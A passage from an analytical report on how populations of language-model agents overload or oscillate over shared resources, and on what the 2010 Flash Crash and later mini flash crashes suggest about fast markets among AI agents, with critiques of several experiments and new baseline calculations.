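When capacity was below about half the population, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson concludes that diversity and learning are harmful when a resource is scarce and useful when it is plentiful. He recommends identical, cheap software for seven cars sharing two charging stations.

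The design weakens this conclusion. Level 1 was a calculation for agents that request the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, and it did not involve a language model. With two places for seven agents, each agent makes a request two sevenths of the time, so average demand equals capacity. Agents at the other levels did not know the capacity or the population size. The comparison therefore measures the value of being given the right probability at least as much as the harm of diversity.

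At the higher levels, each model received the recent numbers of requests and predicted the next one. Code outside the model then used the capacity, which the agent never saw, to convert this forecast into a probability *q* that there would be room. The agent also had a disposition *p*, from 1 for always following the forecast to 0 for doing the opposite. It requested the resource with probability

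*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The seven dispositions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, so if the models make similar forecasts, half of the agents on average will make a request, whatever the forecast is. This results from the formula, not from anything the models have learned. Consistent with this, Johnson found that the average number of requests at level 5 stayed around three to four even when there was room for more.

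A new calculation suggests that this alone could produce most of the crossover. The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload the resource if they tossed Johnson's weighted coin or a fair one.

| Capacity | Weighted coin (level 1) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin is worse up to a capacity of three and better from four, so the lines cross near half the population, as in Johnson's results. At a capacity of one, Johnson's level 5 overloaded the resource 92 percent of the time, close to the 94 percent for fair coins. Overload is low at high capacity, but agents that make only three or four requests then leave places unused, which the measure does not count.

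The groups at level 5 were likewise built into the experiment. A separate program tracked each agent's loyalty to its group and, when that loyalty ran out, moved the agent to a group with a similar disposition. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether such agents would form groups on their own.

### The same problem with larger models

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave a similar task to commercial models. Three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two. The prompts stated the number of agents and the capacity, and agents could see how many had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point by requesting the resource when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost one otherwise.

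When four agents competed for a resource with two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 in 53.8 percent. If each agent requested the resource at random half of the time, they would overload it in 31 percent of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that model size may not explain the difference between larger and smaller models, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts.

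The random baseline is also a demanding standard, because it limits overload, whereas the agents were prompted to maximize their own points. If all four agents made requests with the same probability and none could gain by changing it, each would make a request about 65 percent of the time, and they would overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. By this new calculation, the smaller models were close to the overload rate expected of self-interested agents, and only the larger models were clearly worse.

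The assigned personalities had an even larger effect than model size. With three agents and one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, agents that expected trends to continue in 81 percent, and optimists in 89 percent. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, 20 such agents formed social groups, and attendance at the bar varied around a level slightly above its limit.

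### Which experiments include a delay

The two-server experiment is the only one in which agents saw a shared report older than the previous round. The table separates it from the experiments in which agents saw the latest results, and distinguishes lasting oscillation from herding.

| Experiment | Report older than the previous round? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, no outage | Yes, but still correct | Three swings, until most jobs had finished |
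| Two servers, outage | Yes, and wrong | Herding in the last round |
| Two roads, no message | No | Oscillation for all 60 rounds |
| Two roads, warning | No | Lasting crowd on one road |
| Shared identifier | No, single decision | Herding |
| Seven small models | No | Frequent overload when capacity is scarce |
| Three or four commercial models | No | Frequent overload, with oscillation among contrarians |

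Supply-chain experiments have a longer delay but no shared resource. In the Beer Game, a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory, and orders take effect only after a delay. Small changes in customer demand typically cause swings in orders that grow further up the chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same amplification in teams of identical language-model agents, although their orders varied less than people's. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that such agents can order differently from run to run even with the same demand and stocks.

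No experiment has yet gradually lengthened the information delay in a large population of language-model agents that repeatedly choose between shared resources. Ezaki and colleagues compared delays of one and two rounds, but the agents had too few decisions left for an oscillation to develop. The Huberman–Hogg model's critical delay and its prediction that faster decisions make delayed information more destabilizing therefore remain untested with such agents. None of the experiments demonstrates chaos either.

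### Does diversity still stabilize?

Johnson's results support the older claim about diversity better than his conclusion suggests. The fairest comparison is between identical and different learning agents, since neither group had the right probability in advance. The identical learners did worst when capacity was scarce, because all seven could move together. Johnson calculated their overload instead of running the models, so the evidence is limited, but it is consistent with Huberman and Hogg's work.

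The two lines of research also concern different failures. In the Huberman–Hogg model, every agent uses one of two resources, and a mix of strategies keeps the population from swinging between them. Johnson's agents can request the resource or stay away, and it is overloaded if too many request it. Diversity can reduce the swings around the average number of requests, but if that average is 3.5 and the resource can serve only two, smaller swings will make it overload more often.

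The road experiment shows that a mix of reactions can help when the average reaction is the problem. About 70 percent of agents given only the travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with about 4 percent of agents given the warning. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents had the warning, 95 when all of them did, and 65 when 5 had the warning and the rest had the travel times. The agents were all copies of one model, so the useful differences in their reactions came entirely from what they read.

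Conversely, models from different companies do not always react differently. In the identifier experiments, Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91 to 95 percent of cases, whereas independent choices would have matched in 53 percent. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed these models, but buying from two suppliers might add very little diversity.

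Rewarding success, the older remedy for too little diversity, can also make matters worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for several games, including one in which agents harvest a resource that regrows. In a simulated population of 512 users, users tended to copy the model and the selfish or collective attitude of those who earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the harvesting game yielded 15 percent of the possible range of welfare. In groups of four it yielded 91 percent, partly because a group could consist entirely of cooperative agents and outperform other groups.

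Copying successful behavior has different effects in the two settings because the rewards differ. When two servers share a load, an agent on the crowded one earns less, so copying spreads the agents out. In the harvesting game, an agent that takes more always earns twice as much in that round as one that holds back, and the damage affects everyone later. Copying therefore spreads the behavior that exhausts the resource.

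## Electronic exchanges and fast markets among AI agents

Software already does most of the trading in some of the world's largest markets. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports that algorithms handled 92 percent of US stock trading in 2019. Exchange records therefore show what can happen when fast programs trade with one another for real money. Prices have sometimes collapsed and recovered within minutes, or even milliseconds. Old information may have worsened the largest of these collapses, but a shortage of buyers explains more of the evidence.

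### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US stocks fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15. The two US agencies that oversee futures and stock trading, the CFTC and the SEC, traced this "Flash Crash" to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the agencies' report at length and analyze the trades of every account in the E-mini market. The timeline combines their description of events with one from CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades.

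| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
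| 2:47:15 | Shares in Procter & Gamble, still falling, trade at a low of $39.37 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price, and most stocks have recovered |

The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a loop, because when traders resold the contracts they had bought from the program, the resales added to the volume. A new calculation shows how strong the loop could be. If other business amounts to *B* contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in all, the program settles at a rate of

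0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*k*).

If every buyer keeps its contracts (*k* = 1), the program sells about 10 percent of *B* each minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells 16 percent, and if each changes hands more than 11 times, its sales keep growing until it runs out of contracts. Using volume figures that are a minute old affects how fast sales grow, but the feedback loop would remain even with current figures.

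Contracts did change hands quickly. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they were very active and held few contracts at a time. These accounts made up 34 percent of the volume on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day itself, when total volume more than doubled. They therefore traded at least two thirds more contracts than usual. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

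The high-frequency traders bought some of these contracts at first. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell further. In an earlier version of their study, summarized by Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made prices more volatile by passing contracts around like a "hot potato". According to the later version, the traders' purchases were related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Their usual way of trading could not absorb a sale this large, and the high volume hid this limit.

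Nanex, a market data company, disputes the sell program's role. Golub and colleagues report that Nanex found the program only waited for buyers to accept its offers, and made most of its sales after prices had reached their low. The agencies' figures are consistent with that timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which execute at the best available price instead of waiting for a buyer.

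### The part played by old quotes

Nanex gave more weight to delays in the feed that distributed New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prices. In a falling market, a delayed quote can be higher than the current price. If a stock has dropped to $48 everywhere but the feed still shows a buyer at $49.90 on the NYSE, sellers will send their orders there. ai-CIO's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* describes the likely result, in which brokers try to make trades that are no longer available, other exchanges lose business and the backlog at the NYSE grows.

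This resembles jobs crowding onto the server with the shortest reported queue. It may be worse, because load-balancing models usually assume a fixed delay, while here the crowding could lengthen the delay. Some traders paid for direct feeds with accurate time stamps and could in principle have noticed the problem, but according to ai-CIO, the NYSE discovered the delays only when it examined the data afterwards.

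Old stock quotes could not have misdirected orders for E-mini futures, which trade on only one exchange. According to CME Group, the E-mini also began to fall before stocks did. Delayed quotes might still have affected the E-mini indirectly, by making firms that trade both futures and stocks less willing to buy. ai-CIO suggests that inconsistent prices gave fast traders another reason to pull back. The evidence therefore supports the claim that old quotes could have worsened the crash in stocks, but only weakly supports the claim that they caused the initial fall in futures.

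Uneven delays are also normal on quiet days. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of otherwise typical trading in the stock of Suncor, an energy company. Successive trades on different exchanges reached the system-wide feed in bunches, so everyone who relied on the feed saw the price changes at the same moment, several at a time.

### Why fresher prices would not have been enough

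In the Huberman–Hogg model, current information lets agents correct for each other's moves. But some of the selling in 2010 triggered more selling. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. The sale lowers the price and can trigger the next such order, and fresher prices would only make this happen faster.

Sell orders in individual stocks, including stop-loss orders from small investors, found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from their 2:40 levels.

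The shortage of buyers doesn't require delay either. Kirilenko and colleagues connect it to a theory by Huang and Wang (2008), in which firms must pay to stay ready to trade at all times, so they keep enough capacity for ordinary imbalances but too little for a rare, very large one. When a very large sell order arrives, the price has to fall until someone will take the extra risk. If many firms have similar limits on their holdings, they also stop buying at about the same time, even with perfect information.

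The shape of the crash supports this explanation. The E-mini fell once and recovered over about 20 minutes, as one would expect when a large sale exhausts the available buyers and new ones then arrive. A population that overshoots because of delay would instead swing back and forth.

Delays can also reduce the number of buyers in a way that the computational-ecology models leave out. If news makes a stock more valuable, a faster trader can buy from a slower one that has not yet raised its selling price, and profit at the slower trader's expense. This is known as stale-quote sniping. Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with it on the days before the crash. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds.

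In the server models, a minority of agents with fresh reports helps stabilize the population. In a market, where such agents can profit at the expense of slower traders, they may discourage those traders from offering to buy or sell at all.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

After the 2010 crash, Nanex found many smaller ones in individual stocks. It defined a mini flash crash as a price rise or fall of more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten moves in that direction and none in the other. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted 18,520 of these between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. Their study appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. A later paper, *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, reports that about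 a dozen a day were still occurring.

Johnson and colleagues noticed that the distribution of event sizes changed when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate, so they interpreted the change as a sign that only machines set prices at these speeds.

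Their explanation is a version of the minority game with 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, where *m* is the number of past price movements that traders use. Very fast programs must be simple, so *m* is small and many programs share each strategy. For example, with 1,001 traders and *m* = 2, their formulas give price changes with a standard deviation of about 200 to 290 units. If strategies greatly outnumbered traders, the standard deviation would be about 32. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a university press release, Johnson uses the term "cyber mob" for programs that adopt the same behavior.

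The price data are real, but the crowding of strategies is inferred, because the data do not show who traded or why. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that data on traders' identities may be needed to choose between explanations.

Golub and colleagues proposed a different cause, the intermarket sweep order. US rules protect the best price on each exchange but not the prices behind it. A trader using a sweep order can therefore match the best prices elsewhere and send the rest of a large order to one exchange, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their lists. In October 2008, 58 trades moved the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds, and the last 57 came from sweep orders. The price immediately returned to its earlier level.

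Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four volatile months. They attributed 68 percent to sweep orders and 5 percent to automatic routing between exchanges, and could not classify the remaining 28 percent. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule for crashes was an unlikely cause because sudden rises were about as common as falls. This symmetry is consistent with Golub and colleagues' explanation, since sweep orders can buy or sell. However, the public data they used don't show whether a burst of sweep orders came from one trader or from several programs reacting to the same signal.

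Other evidence points to single large orders and a lack of offers. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that one market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of these crashes. One order cannot be a cycle of programs reacting to each other, although such reactions might have removed the offers that would have absorbed it.

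Henrichs and colleagues extended this work to two later years, counting 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on a falling price had to buy shares. Even without that day, 2021 had 84 percent more events than 2014.

The largest price jumps tended to occur after relatively little trading, and the difference between the best buying and selling prices grew before an event began. Many events came just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that gaps left by canceled offers are probably more important than fast reactions, and that it doesn't matter whether programs or people cancel the offers. This is a plausible explanation of the timing and prices,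 but they did not have the full order records needed to see the cancellations directly.

Evidence from high-frequency traders' own trades is mixed. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that these traders usually absorb other traders' excess orders when one stock's price jumps, but take more offers than they supply when several stocks jump at the same time. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that these firms trigger sudden price shocks, but found that they trade in the direction of a shock while it is happening. The paper also warns that the results depend on how researchers define a shock.

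None of these studies tests the Huberman–Hogg prediction of regular swings. The usual definition of a mini flash crash excludes such swings because it requires the price to keep moving in one direction. A test would need to measure how out of date each trader's price information was and check whether the price repeatedly reversed with a period consistent with that delay.

### Halts, auctions and deliberate delays

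Exchanges can slow trading in several ways, but slower trading is not necessarily more stable. The table compares how four safeguards affect the quantities in the computational-ecology models.

| Safeguard | Revision rate | Information | Feedback | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Zero trades for a short time | Late reports can catch up | Interrupts chains of stop-loss orders | Orders move to thinner markets that stay open |
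| Frequent batch auctions | At most one trade decision takes effect per auction | A tiny lead in speed matters less | Buyers and sellers meet at one price | Everyone acts at once, and there may still be too few buyers |
| Delay on incoming orders | Unchanged | Slower traders can update their quotes in time | Unchanged | Orders reflect older information |
| Adding contrary strategies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker | Somebody must know which strategies are popular |

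The 2010 pause is the best-known evidence for halts. The exchange's software stopped trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the auction let the exchange find a price at which supply met demand.

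The price stopped falling immediately after the pause, so the pause probably had an effect, but one event cannot show what would have happened without it. The price was already far below its earlier level, so bargain hunters might have started buying anyway.

Uncoordinated halts can do harm because stopping trade on one exchange does not stop people from selling on others. The NYSE had a "slow mode" that switched a stock from automatic to manual trading after a large price change. CME Group points out that Procter & Gamble's stock entered this mode at 2:45:52, after the futures price had begun to recover, but kept falling for more than a minute. Brokers had sent their orders to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers. CME Group has an interest in contrasting its own pause with a competitor's, and Nanex rejected the claim that slow mode caused the crash.

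In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. Being a microsecond faster then gives a trader little advantage, which should reduce stale-quote sniping. In the Huberman–Hogg model, however, having all agents revise their choices at once can cause overshooting. Auctions can avoid this if traders submit a list of how much they would buy or sell at each price. The exchange can then find the price that balances supply and demand before anyone trades, whereas agents choosing servers learn how many others chose the same one only after they have committed.

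Auctions help less when traders fix their quantity in advance, like the farmers in the cobweb model or a fund that sells regardless of price. An auction also could not have found buyers for tens of thousands of contracts at the old price in 2010 if traders were offering to buy only about a thousand.

Some exchanges instead delay incoming orders. The US stock exchange IEX, for example, holds them for 350 microseconds, during which it can update prices that depend on other markets. This protects slower traders. In the Huberman–Hogg model, however, a delay that applies to all agents is destabilizing unless they reconsider less often. Suppose that programs with a feedback gain of 3.4 reconsider every millisecond on average and use information that is 0.3 milliseconds old. The population is stable because the information is newer than the stability limit of 0.57 milliseconds. Adding IEX's delay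 would raise its age to 0.65 milliseconds and make the population unstable. This example illustrates only the direction of the effect and does not describe IEX's behavior, because the feedback gain of its traders has not been measured.

Johnson and colleagues propose weakening the feedback directly. In their model, adding traders with random strategies reduces price swings by a factor of up to 1.4, and adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies reduces them by a factor of about ten. This agrees with the older work on diversity, but it is a model result. In a real crash, someone would have to risk money by buying while everyone else sold.

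A narrower option is to restrict the orders that seem to do the most damage. Golub and colleagues cite Wood, Upson and McInish (2012), who found that sweep orders made up 32 percent of volume during the 2010 crash but more than half of the contribution to price variance. They suggested considering a halt to these orders when the whole market is volatile. They also found that sweep orders sped up the recovery, so a halt might slow both the fall and the recovery.

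### Fast markets among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that AI agents may trade with one another on a large scale, creating economic value independently of human labor. It calls such a system a "sandbox economy" and classifies these economies by whether people design them or they emerge spontaneously, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. In the default case, agents take part in existing markets, so trouble among them could spread quickly to everyone else. The paper offers a forecast and a classification of possible markets, but does not measure how stable they would be.

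Speed is one reason for concern, though a faster model is not always more likely to cause oscillation. Suppose that each agent takes *T* seconds to read a report and decide, and immediately starts its next decision. At any moment, its choice is based on information between *T* and 2*T* old. In a new calculation that assumes the agents' decisions are spread evenly over time, the population starts to oscillate when the feedback gain exceeds about 1.2. The first swings have a period of 3*T*, because the average age of the information, 1.5*T*, is then half a cycle.

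The threshold does not depend on the agents' thinking time, *T*. If agents think for ten seconds, the swings take 30 seconds, and with a model ten times faster they take three seconds. The faster population is no less stable, but a person watching it has a tenth of the time to react. If the reports are already *r* seconds old, the period becomes 3*T* + 2*r*, and the threshold drops towards 1 as thinking becomes faster.

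Waiting between decisions helps much more than thinking faster. If each agent waits nine times as long as it thinks, the ages of the agents' information range from *T* to 11*T*, and the threshold rises to about 5.2. But an owner may not want its agent to wait, since agents that revised more often than their rivals did better in Greenwald's simulated price wars. A marketplace could instead limit how often each agent changes its orders.

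Shared models are the other main concern. In the experiments of Ezaki and colleagues, copies of one model often crowded onto the same server or road, and models from different companies sometimes made nearly identical choices. The experiments tested language-model agents, but on simple tasks without money, so the claim that the same similarity would make many trading agents sell at once is an analogy. The analogy is worrying because Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders stop absorbing other traders' orders when several stocks jump together. If agents with a common model withdrew from many markets at the same time, all of those markets could be left with too few buyers.

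Some agent markets will probably be calmer than a futures exchange. Shopping agents buy for people with different needs, budgets and deadlines, so a small price change should move only a few of them. They usually don't buy with borrowed money, so a falling price can't force them to repay a loan. Fixed budgets may also steady prices, as they probably did in Spawn. These arguments depend on how each market works and would not apply to agents that trade financial assets with borrowed money.

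Better forecasting could steady a system or destabilize it. An agent that expects a server to be crowded, and allows for others making the same forecast, can help keep the load even. An agent that expects other buyers to withdraw from a market has a reason to sell first. If many agents make this forecast, their selling makes prices fall earlier, and a more accurate model might only make them sell sooner. A language model could also recognize that a fall has no basis in the news and buy, as the traders who ended the 2010 crash in effect did. The more common response will depend on what the agents' owners reward and how much loss they allow.

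Kirilenko and colleagues note that E-mini traders had no obligation to keep offering to buy and sell. An agent marketplace could require some participants to keep their offers open for a minimum time. This would prevent offers from vanishing all at once, but it would also expose those participants to stale-quote sniping, so they would probably charge more in normal conditions.

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers insulating an agent market, partly or completely, so that instability cannot spread to the human economy. The 2010 crash shows a possible benefit and a possible drawback of doing so. Traders who bought futures and sold stocks spread the fall from futures to stocks. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, a broader category of traders who could trade this way also took on most of the 30,000-contract imbalance in the futures market. Isolating that market might have protected stocks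 but made futures fall further. Similarly, all the buyers in an insulated agent economy would have to come from inside it, and they may be running the same model as the sellers.
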